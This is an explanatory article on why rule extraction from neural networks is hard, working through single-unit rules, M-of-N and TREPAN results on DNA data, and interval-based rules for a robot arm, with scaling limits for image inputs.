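# Why It Is Hard to Extract Explanations from Neural Networks Trained on Images and Other Raw Data

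## Neural networks, rules and what counts as an explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an answer through many small sums. A training procedure finds the settings for those sums by working through examples. On many tasks the finished network is more accurate than a program made of readable rules, but its answers come without reasons. What the network has learned is stored in its settings. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, puts the number of settings in deep networks at millions and sometimes trillions.

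*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces attempts to get reasons out of trained networks to Gallant's expert systems of 1988, which held their knowledge in a network. Gallant wrote a routine that turned a simple network into logical rules, so that people could follow the system's inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on this kind of work and found that research was busy in the 1990s, then slowed and picked up again only in recent years. Most of the methods suit small networks whose inputs take a few separate values, such as yes and no, unlike photographs and sensor readings.

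### A single unit

The building block of a network is the unit. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds zero and 0 if it does not. In 1997 Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, worked through a unit with five inputs, x1 to x5, each of them either true (1) or false (0). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the constant is −9, so the unit outputs 1 when

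6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Three rules describe this unit completely. It outputs 1

- if x1, x2 and x3 are true;
- if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false;
- if x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false.

The second rule guarantees a total of at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which exceeds zero. The inputs it leaves out cannot lower this total, since x3 adds either 0 or 4 and x4 adds nothing. Without the condition on x5, the total could fall to −3, so the rule cannot be any shorter. The weights also show that x1 is indispensable, because the total never rises above −1 when x1 is false, and that x4 has no influence. The three rules combine into one, which requires x1 and at least two of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5". Researchers call a condition of the form "at least two of these three" an M-of-N rule, and such rules matter a good deal in the work on DNA.

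This unit is fully explained. Craven and Shavlik point out that a full explanation is possible in principle for any network that classifies inputs with discrete values, because the number of possible inputs is finite (32 in this case).

### Layers, training and hidden units

A neural network arranges many units in layers, and the input layer holds the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each input unit sends its value to the units of the next layer, which compute their own values and pass them on until the signal reaches the output. The units between the input and output layers are called hidden units. In most networks, a unit's output follows a smooth curve instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A network that sorts inputs into several classes usually has one output unit for each class, and its answer is the class whose unit has the highest value.

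Training sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this many times. The procedure favours correct outputs, but nothing in it pushes a hidden unit to represent a property that people have a name for.

According to Craven and Shavlik, hidden units make a network hard to understand in two ways. First, they combine inputs, so one input may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, depending on the other inputs, and may have no definite effect on its own. Second, they tend to form distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units represents each thing and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*,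 contrasted these with local representations, in which one unit represents one thing.

Suppose a layer has five hidden units. Units 1, 2 and 4 are active for a chimpanzee, units 1, 2 and 5 for a gorilla, and units 2, 3 and 4 for a parrot. No unit stands for chimpanzees alone. Now suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, an example from Hinton and colleagues. Training strengthens the connections that lead out of units 1, 2 and 4. The gorilla pattern shares two of those units, so the network now also rates it as more likely that gorillas like onions. The network can make this sensible guess without extra machinery, which is a large part of why distributed representations are useful. But they also make the network hard to explain, because "unit 4 is active" has no translation into English, and neither does a rule built from such conditions.

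### Inputs with names and inputs without

Stan and colleagues illustrate the if-then rule with a made-up medical example: if a patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high. A doctor can check this rule against her medical knowledge and dispute it if it looks wrong. She can also ask what the result would be if the patient had never smoked. She can do all this because "smoker = yes" means something on its own.

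A single pixel means nothing to a person on its own. LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* describes a network whose input is a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, each a shade of grey between 0.0 for white and 1.0 for black. One could write a rule for it in the same form as the doctor's: if pixel 406 is above 0.5 and pixel 433 is below 0.2, the digit is a 7. The rule is short and its logic is plain, but it is useless to a reader because pixel 406 is only a spot near the middle of the picture. It may hold part of a 7, part of a 4 or blank paper, and if the writer had started a millimetre further to the left, it would hold something else. Raw measurements of this kind are called low-level inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has three such inputs per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all.

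The number of possible rules also makes extraction hard. Each yes-or-no input can appear in a rule as true, appear as false, or be left out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ different rules, as Craven and Shavlik note. The five-input unit allows 243. A purely black-and-white image of a digit, with 784 inputs, allows 3⁷⁸⁴, a number with 375 digits. Some early methods kept the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule, but even a limit of three leaves about 640 million candidates for the image, and rules about three pixels are unlikely to capture much of what separates one digit from another. A better search method is also unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Zhou cites a proof by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network as networks grow.

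### Three families of rule extraction

Rule extraction translates a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The usual classification, from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), groups methods by how much they use the inside of the network.

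Decompositional methods use a network's weights to find rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combine those rules. Craven and Shavlik give a small example with three hidden units. The first is active when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true. The output is 1 when any of the three is active. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output rule leaves rules about the inputs only. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues state, the method assumes that units take discrete values after training, such as on or off. A unit that usually takes values such as 0.4 or 0.6 does not fit into such a rule without some loss.

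Pedagogical methods ignore the weights and treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and fit rules or a tree to the record. This produces a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that copies the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik presented a well-known example from the mid-1990s, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN grows a decision tree. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data near the tips of the tree, where few training examples arrive. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up new examples and running the network on them. It draws a value for each input at random, following the frequencies in the training data, and always extends the tree where doing so could most improve the match with the network. Since it needs only the network's outputs, it works on any kind of classifier.

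Eclectic methods do some of both. They examine the units or the weights, but the rules they produce link inputs directly to outputs. A method might use the weights to discard inputs that can have little effect on the output, then query the network to find out how the others affect it.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

How good is a set of extracted rules? The standard measures also come from Andrews and colleagues, and Zhou defines them as follows. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the right answer. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, and researchers usually estimate it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. (A fourth measure, consistency, concerns whether rules from different training runs classify the test examples alike.)

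TREPAN's results on 303 heart-disease records illustrate these measures. The network was right on 84.5% of the test cases, the extracted tree on 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the records by a standard program on 71.0%. The extracted tree gave the network's answer in 94.1% of cases and had about 12 questions. These are good figures, but the number of questions is only a stand-in for comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and count questions because they have no better measure. A list of two rules about pixels would score very well on length but could still be hard to understand. Stan and colleagues warn that putting a description into the form of rules does not by itself make it comprehensible, since that also depends on how the description names things and relates them to what the reader knows.

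Fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a network sorts 100 patients into ill and healthy and is wrong about 10 of them. The extracted rules agree with the network on every patient except five of those 10, whom they classify correctly. Fidelity and accuracy are then both 95%. Changing the rules to match the network on all 100 patients would raise fidelity to 100% but lower accuracy to 90%. Zhou made this argument in general form and concluded that the field had mixed up two goals. Someone who wants a good readable classifier, and uses the network only as a step towards it, should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse, and should not count it as a success when the rules outperform the network, because rules that correct its mistakes misdescribe it.

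Fidelity is therefore the measure that matters for explanation, and it is also in tension with comprehensibility. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that breaks a network down into a complete list of rules with 100% fidelity. A shorter selection from the list is easier to read but matches the network less often. The loss can be small, since the first few rules account for most of the fidelity, but the first rules to be dropped are presumably those for unusual cases, which may be the ones somebody wants explained.

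### One decision or the whole network

El Mekkaoui and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers a single decision and global if it covers everything the network does. Craven and Shavlik instead use "local" for rules about single units and "global" for rules about the whole network. In El Mekkaoui's sense, when the five-input unit has x1 and x2 true and the rest false, one rule explains its output of 1, but explaining the unit as a whole takes all three rules. A rule that only has to hold for one input and its neighbours has fewer chances to be wrong, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) rates local explanations as more faithful than global ones for this or a similar reason. However, a local explanation may not help with the next input. Much of the work on photographs is local in this sense, including heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by its estimated influence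 on one answer.

Whatever its form and scope, one can ask the same three questions of any description that a researcher has extracted from a network:

1. Is it faithful to the network?
2. Can a person follow it?
3. Can that person tell from it what would happen to the output if the input changed?

A description that passes on all three counts is explanatory knowledge about the network. A faithful description can still fail on the third count, because researchers usually measure fidelity as agreement on a test set. If x2 and x4 happen to have the same value in all the available data, then replacing x2 with x4 throughout the correct rules for the five-input unit produces rules that still match the unit on every example. Their fidelity is 100%, and they are as short as the correct ones. But they wrongly imply that switching x4 from true to false can change the output from 1 to 0, when x4 has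 a weight of zero. The error shows up only when somebody changes x4 without changing x2 and runs the unit again.

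## DNA sequences: rules from a network whose inputs have names

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, obtained short, fairly readable rules from networks that classify stretches of DNA. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, G, T and C, so each input to these networks can take only a few separate values, which suits rule extraction. Unlike most people who train a network, Towell and Shavlik also had a set of rules that experts had already proposed for the same task.

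### Two tasks from molecular biology

One task was to recognise promoters in bacteria. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds and starts the expression of a gene. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The other sequences came from a piece of virus DNA that does not bind the enzyme, so it presumably contains no promoters.

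Biologists number the letters from the point where copying of the gene would begin, with positions −50 to −1 before it and 1 to 7 after it. The network has four yes-or-no inputs for each position, one per letter, for a total of 228. Each input stands for a statement such as "position −12 is T". A molecular biologist can make sense of this statement without looking at the other 227 inputs, because the enzyme binds around positions −10 and −35, and position −12 is part of the first binding site.

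The other task was to recognize splice junctions. When the cells of higher organisms make a protein, they cut out some stretches of the genetic sequence, the introns, and keep the rest, the exons. Given 60 letters, the network has to decide whether the middle is a boundary from exon to intron, from intron to exon, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples because their computers could not handle more.

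### Building the biologists' rules into the network

Towell and Shavlik took 14 rules for promoters from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs matches in the minus-10 and minus-35 regions and a suitable "conformation", which concerns the twist of the DNA helix. The rules list four alternative patterns for each of these three requirements. For example, one minus-10 pattern is TATAAT, starting at position −14.

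On their own, the rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they were right only about the half that were not promoters. They failed because they required perfect matches, and no letter appears in every promoter. The most typical letters of the minus-10 region each appear in about 85% of promoters. If they vary independently, three of them appear together in only about 61%, and the rules required many more than three. The 21 textbook rules for splice junctions classified 61% of the examples correctly, largely because they also tended to reject sequences, labeling them "neither".

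A program called KBANN turned the rules into a network. It created a unit for each conclusion in the rules, such as "minus-10", and gave heavy weights to the links from that conclusion's conditions. Where several rules led to the same conclusion, it added a unit for each alternative. It also added many links with small weights, so that training could bring in letters that the biologists had left out. Before training, the network gave the same answers as the rules. Training then adjusted the weights to fit the examples. Towell and Shavlik call the result a knowledge-based network. Its hidden units have names from the start, unlike those of an ordinary network, which begin with random weights and no meaning.

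### Why trying every combination fails

The direct way to extract rules from a trained unit is to try every subset of its inputs and keep those whose weights exceed the threshold whatever the values of the other inputs. The signs of the weights shorten this search. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards 1, so a rule for when the unit is active never needs that input to be false. It also never needs an input with a negative weight to be true. Craven points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) that each input is then either in the rule or out of it, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates for n inputs instead of 3ⁿ.

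The number of subsets still doubles with every additional input. A unit with seven inputs has 128, and a unit with 20 has about a million. A unit that receives all 228 inputs of the promoter network has about 4 × 10⁶⁸, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

Early researchers therefore limited the search. Towell and Shavlik report that in 1988 Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own subset search, which capped the number of rules per unit. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for the splice junctions.

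Many of these rules were nearly the same. In one shortened list, the minus-35 region counted as matched if conditions a and b held, or a and d, or b and d, which is the same as "at least 2 of a, b and d". Towell and Shavlik noticed that such patterns were common and designed an algorithm that looks directly for rules of this form, called M-of-N rules.

### The M-of-N algorithm

The algorithm treats inputs with nearly equal weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many of them are true. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik's earlier account of the method, gives the example of a unit with seven inputs, x1 to x7, and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the inputs, x1, x3 and x6, have weights between 6.0 and 6.2. The other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

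The algorithm first clusters the weights by repeatedly joining the two closest groups until no two groups lie within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with two groups, three weights near 6 and four near 1. It then replaces each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1.

Next it drops the groups that cannot matter. If all four small inputs are true, they contribute 4.4. Together with one large input the total is 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two large inputs reach 12.2 without any help. The small inputs never decide the outcome, so the algorithm removes them. (With a threshold of 10.4 they would have to stay, because one large input and all four small ones would then be enough.)

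These changes can shift the point at which a unit switches on, so the algorithm retrains all the units' thresholds while holding the weights fixed. It also makes each unit's output curve steeper during retraining, so that the unit behaves more like a switch. In the example unit, the threshold hardly changes. The algorithm then writes the rule that the unit is active if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among x1, x3 and x6 exceeds 10.9, and simplifies it to "2 of x1, x3 and x6".

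Simplification is harder when two groups remain. Suppose a unit has four inputs with weight 5.1, three with weight 3.5, and a threshold of 10.0. Describing it takes three rules. The unit is active if two heavier inputs are true (10.2), if one heavier and two lighter inputs are true (12.1), or if all three lighter inputs are true (10.5). If a unit would need more than five such rules, the algorithm leaves its rule as weights and a threshold.

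For a given number of units, the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, so the method avoids the exponential search. This speed requires some approximation. Averaging changes the weights slightly, and the check for groups that cannot matter is often less strict than in the worked unit. In practice, the algorithm also removes any group that is not needed to classify any of the training examples correctly. The network's classification of a sequence unlike those examples might depend on a removed group, in which case the rules could classify it differently.

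### What came out

Towell and Shavlik tested the rules on sequences not used in training. On the promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network, with no statistically significant difference, and significantly more accurate than the rules from the subset search and from three methods that learn rules without a network. On the splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate than the network and much more accurate than the subset rules. Two of the three methods that learn without a network did as well as the M-of-N rules there.

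The M-of-N rules also had high fidelity, giving the network's answer for 99% of the promoter examples and 93% of the splice-junction examples, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset rules. But Towell and Shavlik measured this on the training examples, which probably overstates the fidelity. When the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The promoter task has only two answers, so the rules were right in 90% of the promoter cases the network got wrong.

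Towell and Shavlik explain that extracting rules removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. The rules therefore classify better than the network but describe it less faithfully.

The promoter rules that Towell and Shavlik print are nine in number, extracted from a network with about 3,000 links. They call them "somewhat murky" but far more comprehensible than the network itself. One of the four minus-10 rules shows what they mean. It holds when the following total exceeds 10:

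- 3.8 for each of T at −13, A at −12, A at −10 and T at −8
- plus 3.0 for each of G at −13 and C at −10
- minus 3.0 for each of A at −13 and T at −10

A sequence with all four of the favoured letters scores 15.2. If the A at −10 changes to G, the score drops to 11.4 and the rule still holds. If it changes to T, the score drops to 8.4 and the rule fails. A reader can therefore work out what a given mutation would do to this rule. To predict its effect on the final answer, the reader must also check the three other minus-10 rules, since any one of them is enough, but this takes only a few minutes by hand.

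Biologists could recognise much of what was in these rules. The letters with large weights were mostly those that the original rules had named, and the main correction was to accept an imperfect match. The rules also resemble weight matrices, which biologists already used to score each letter at each position. The network had learned to ignore the conformation rules. One of the rival methods also dropped them and another rarely used them, so this result is probably not an artefact of the extraction. Towell and Shavlik took it as evidence that letters outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. With only 106 sequences, this is a lead for biologists to follow up, but it shows that people can use extracted rules to learn about the world as well as about the network.

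The evidence that the rules are comprehensible is weaker. It consists of counts of rules and conditions, plus Towell and Shavlik's own interpretation of the rules.

### TREPAN: asking the network instead of opening it

TREPAN, the tree-growing program that treats a network as a black box, is a useful comparison because it needs no built-in rules. It builds its tree from M-of-N questions. For each question, it finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, such as "position −12 is T", then tries to improve on it by adding conditions. Each addition either leaves the required number unchanged or raises it by one, so "2 of a and b" may become "2 of a, b and c" or "3 of a, b and c".

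TREPAN generates only examples that fit the answers to earlier questions. On a branch for sequences with T at −12, for example, every generated sequence has T there. Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN use at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each question. To decide which branch to extend first, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those for which the tree and network give different answers. A branch that receives 40% of the inputs, with different answers for 10% of them, scores 0.04, so it is extended before a branch that receives 5%, with different answers for 40% of them, which scores 0.02.

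Besides the heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on a larger promoter set, on DNA sequences that may or may not code for a protein, and on the votes of members of Congress, from which the network had to predict each member's party. All figures below come from test examples. A standard program, C4.5, grew the ordinary tree directly from the data.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | Fidelity of extracted tree |
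|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees had between 9 and 12 questions on average. For protein coding, the ordinary tree had 155 questions and the extracted tree had 10, although each of the 10 could contain many conditions. Fidelity was lowest on the promoters, where the extracted tree gave a different answer from the network on about one sequence in seven. In his thesis, Craven allowed up to 31 questions and used at least 10,000 examples per question, and fidelity on the promoters rose to 89.1%. These fidelity figures can't be compared with the 99% for the M-of-N rules, which was measured on training examples from a smaller set of promoters.

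### Structure, size and names

The M-of-N algorithm depends on the rules that Towell and Shavlik built into the network. It can attach a label such as "minus-10" to an extracted rule only if the hidden unit keeps its original meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik inspected their networks and found that the meanings were usually stable. But they warn that if the experts' vocabulary lacks a term that the task requires, training will use an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's label will then mislead the reader. They say the method is limited to knowledge-based networks, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions.

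Wrong rules can also do harm. Towell and Shavlik tested deliberately corrupted rules on 432 artificial figures that differ in six properties, such as head shape and jacket colour, and for which they knew the correct rules. One task was to pick out the figures with exactly two of six listed traits. When the network could learn this task, the algorithm always recovered the correct rule. However, with seven of the 15 corrupted versions of the rule, the network could not learn even its training examples. Swapping a single correct condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the same task reliably from 47% of the figures.

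A network can be described faithfully even without built-in rules. The promoter networks in Craven's thesis started without any, and TREPAN still described them fairly well. The first test in one promoter tree is whether at least four of ten conditions hold, all of them about positions in the minus-10 and minus-35 regions, although no one had built knowledge of these regions into the network. But another test in the same tree requires at least four of 17 conditions, scattered from position −49 to position 3. Each condition makes sense to a biologist, but the test as a whole corresponds to no obvious property of DNA. Built-in rules help here because they supply intermediate terms that break up a long list of conditions.

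The structure of the problem also helped with extracting rules. A promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and the protein, and several sites can supply these bonds. This is already close to an M-of-N rule, as Towell and Shavlik note when they caution that their method may be ideally suited to sequence problems.

Network size seems to have mattered less, at least for the sizes used at the time. One of the six tasks in Craven's thesis was diagnosing faults on telephone lines, for which he applied TREPAN to groups of 20 networks. A group had on average 942 units and about 10,800 weights and thresholds, several times as many as the promoter network, and the fidelity was 89.3%. Since TREPAN doesn't use the weights, the work of growing a tree depends mainly on the number of inputs and how many examples it generates. However, a larger network may compute something too complicated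 for a tree of 31 questions to capture.

The effect of named inputs is the hardest to test, because all of these tasks had them: letters at numbered positions, symptoms, votes, telephone-line readings. A thought experiment gives some idea of how much the names matter. Suppose someone numbers the promoter network's inputs from 1 to 228 and discards the record of what each number means, so that "position −12 is T" becomes "input 155 is on". The accuracy, fidelity and length of the extracted rules would stay the same, and a reader could still calculate what happens when input 155 changes. But a biologist could no longer recognise the binding regions, notice that the conformation rules had gone, or object to any of the rules.

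The names also depend on work that people did before training. Towell and Shavlik's promoters are aligned so that copying starts at the same place in every sequence, which gives position −12 the same meaning each time. If the sequences were shifted by varying amounts, the letter at that position would be inside the binding region in some examples and outside it in others. Photographs usually aren't aligned this way.

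Craven adopts Michalski's requirement that the parts of a learned description be "directly interpretable in natural language", but his counts of questions and conditions do not measure whether they are.

For images, Craven points to a different kind of analysis. Pomerleau and Touretzky studied a network that steered a vehicle using 30-by-32-pixel pictures of the road, or 960 inputs. They moved and turned the road in the picture, recorded how strongly a hidden unit responded each time, and plotted the response against the road's position and orientation, rather than looking for rules about pixels. Craven notes that such methods describe only some aspect of a network, whereas extracted rules are meant to describe the whole network. The plots are easy to read because the researchers chose two quantities that drivers understand and changed the pixels only by varying those quantities.

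## A robot arm: rules over continuous measurements

The joint angles of a robot arm have names, as the letters of a DNA sequence do, but they vary continuously. A joint can stand at 30 degrees, 30.1 degrees or anywhere in between, so nobody can list every possible input. Thrun extracted rules from such a network in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (NIPS 1994) and proved that each rule held for the network without exception.

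The arm was a five-jointed Mitsubishi RV-M1 standing on a table. Some joint positions would drive its tip into the table and damage the robot. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to take the joint angles and calculate the tip's three coordinates and its angle to the table. Thrun wanted rules that separate safe positions, where the tip's calculated height is at or above the table top, from unsafe ones.

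He says the network had four input, five hidden and four output units. The four outputs fit the task, but the arm has five joints, and he counts ten limits on the inputs of a rule, two for each joint. The network therefore probably had five inputs.

The M-of-N algorithm could translate the promoter network one unit at a time because its hidden units started out with names and behaved almost like switches. The arm network's hidden units had no names and took any value between 0 and 1, and the computation was spread across them. Thrun therefore looked for rules that link the inputs directly to the network's output.

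### Proving a rule with intervals

Each of Thrun's rules gives a range for every joint angle and labels the positions within those ranges either all safe or all unsafe. With two inputs, a rule covers a rectangle, and with three, a box. The same idea extends to any number of inputs, and "box" here refers to all of these regions.

A box contains infinitely many positions, so testing them one by one cannot prove a rule. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit an interval within which its value must lie. The method starts from the assumption that some input in the box gets the opposite answer, and narrows the intervals accordingly. If an interval becomes empty, no such input exists, which proves the rule.

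A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the steps. Its output is σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2), where σ is a smooth curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and zero to 0.5. The unit assigns an input to class C if the output exceeds 0.5, which happens when 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 exceeds zero.

The rule "if x₁ is at least 0.8, the class is C" holds for every value of x₂. It would be false only if some input with x₁ ≥ 0.8 produced an output of 0.5 or less. Among these inputs, the weighted sum is lowest when x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 3.2 + 0 − 2 = 1.2. The output is therefore never lower than σ(1.2), which is about 0.77.

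This calculation runs forwards, from the inputs to the output, but the method also runs backwards. If the weaker rule "if x₁ is at least 0.3, the class is C" is false, some input with x₁ of at least 0.3 has a weighted sum of zero or less, which means that x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5. Since x₁ is at least 0.3, x₂ can be at most 0.2, and since x₂ is at least 0, x₁ can be at most 0.5. The intervals shrink to 0.3–0.5 for x₁ and 0–0.2 for x₂, but neither becomes empty, so the method does not prove the rule. The rule is in fact false, because the sum is −0.4 when x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1.

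The inputs to a layer must satisfy the constraints from many units at once. Thrun finds the new limits by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such constraints. He repeatedly applies it layer by layer, forwards and backwards. The intervals never widen, so they converge. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, showed that one run is enough for a network with a single layer of weights, and that the intervals of deeper networks converge exponentially on average.

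Every rule the method proves is true, but it can miss some true rules. Suppose two hidden units always have equal values, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the output depends on their difference. That difference is always zero, but a forward pass that tracks only the two intervals computes a range of −0.6 to 0.6. Backward passes can recover some of the lost information, but Thrun acknowledges that treating the layers separately can prevent the method from detecting correct rules.

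Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a similar limit for simpler interval methods, which only pass intervals forwards, in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about the network that interval analysis cannot prove. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), leading programs for verifying networks still pass provable bounds from unit to unit, although the general problem is NP-hard.

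### Growing a rule from one joint position

To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from a random joint position. The network's output for that position is already a rule, but a useless one because its box contains only that point. He widened the ranges in small steps, running the analysis after each one to check that the larger box still belonged to one class. When a rule was finished, he started again from another random position that no existing rule covered.

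One of these starting positions had the joints at 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. It grew into this rule:

- if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, the position is safe.

Eight of the ten limits have disappeared. The rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions by volume, and Thrun reports that he often found rules this general. The rule also makes sense to someone who knows the arm, because it leaves out joint 1, the base, which turns the arm from side to side without raising or lowering the tip.

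An operator can use this rule to predict the network's answers. If joint 2 is at 80° and joint 3 is at 20°, the network will classify the position as safe wherever she moves the other three joints. This is a much stronger guarantee than high fidelity on a test set because it covers positions nobody has tried. However, it guarantees only the network's answer, so the arm may still hit the table if the network gets the height wrong somewhere in the box. The rule also doesn't apply outside the box, so if joint 2 moves to 95°, the operator needs another rule to predict the network's answer.

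### How much the rules covered

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an ideal set of rules as always correct, complete, small and quick to find. Thrun's rules are always correct, but he could not make them both complete and few. His table gives these averages, with the rules for safe and unsafe positions taken together:

| Rules extracted | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by all of them |
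|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun states in the text that 11 rules are enough on average to cover more than half of the space, but in the table even 100 rules cover slightly less than half. He does not explain the difference. On either figure, coverage grows quickly at first, and then each further gain takes many more rules. Going from 1,000 rules to 10,000 added only about 23 percentage points and left nearly a sixth of the space without a rule.

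The rules also overlap heavily. The volumes of the 10,000 boxes add up to more than 33 times the whole space, so a position that falls under any rule falls under about 40 on average. A reader who wants to explain one position can choose the simplest of these, but the full list is far from a compact summary of the network.

Thrun found that the rules were general for positions well inside a class and more specific where the tip came close to the table. This is inconvenient for an operator, who needs rules mainly when the arm is near the table.

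### Why boxes leave gaps

The two-input unit shows where the extra rules are needed. Its class C contains all points with x₁ + x₂ above 0.5, so its boundary is a diagonal line across one corner of a square. The rules "x₁ is above 0.5" and "x₂ is above 0.5" cover 86% of the class, leaving a triangle along the diagonal. The rule "x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.25" fills half of that triangle and leaves two smaller ones, which each need another box, and so on. Five rules cover 96% of the class, nine cover 98% and 17 cover 99%. Halving the uncovered area takes about twice as many rules, and no finite number covers the whole class, because boxes with sides parallel to the axes can't exactly fit a diagonal boundary. The same problem arises with a curved boundary.

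The problem grows with the number of inputs. Boxes half as wide leave a gap half as thick, but more of them must fit along the boundary. With two inputs, the boundary is a line and needs twice as many boxes. With three, it is a surface and needs four times as many. Each further input doubles this factor, so five inputs need 16 times as many. Inputs that don't affect the answer don't count, which is probably the case for the arm's base joint. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, if the boundary slants in every direction, halving the gap multiplies the number of boxes by 2⁷⁸³, a 236-digit number.

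This growth also occurred in later work with very few inputs. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, also grew boxes from single points, and chose four data sets because none had more than six inputs. Their program looks for uncovered points on an evenly spaced grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a balance-scale data set, 746 rules covered 83% of the points to which the network gave a clear answer, and reaching 95% took about 2,960.

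Their most extreme result comes from the 432 artificial figures, each with six properties, that Towell and Shavlik also used. For one task on these figures, the program produced an average of 47,211 rules, which covered only 81% of the input space. A list of the network's answers for all 432 figures would be about a hundred times shorter. There are so many rules partly because they also describe inputs between the real figures, such as a head shape halfway between round and square. The program itself must cause some of the excess, since Thrun reports that validity interval analysis found compact rules for problems in this family.

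### Slanted sides and small errors

The single condition "x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5" describes the two-input unit exactly, so rules with slanted sides need fewer pieces. Thrun's analysis can be used to prove these rules too. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, used such flat-sided shapes and could make the fidelity as high as he wanted. However, these rules are harder to read, because a limit on a weighted sum of five joint angles is harder to picture than a limit on one joint.

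Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, measured how many flat-sided shapes it takes to describe a region. For a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, an exact description took 131 shapes on average and more than 6,000 seconds of computing, while covering about 91% of the region took only 15 shapes. An exact description is possible because each unit's response in these networks is made of straight pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

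With images, the numbers rise much faster. Zhang and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits, let every pixel of one picture vary slightly, and used shapes to describe the variations that the network still classified correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, two shapes covered all of these variations. Covering three quarters of them took 40 shapes at 0.07, 290 at 0.08, and 563 at 0.09. These shapes describe only small variations of a single picture.

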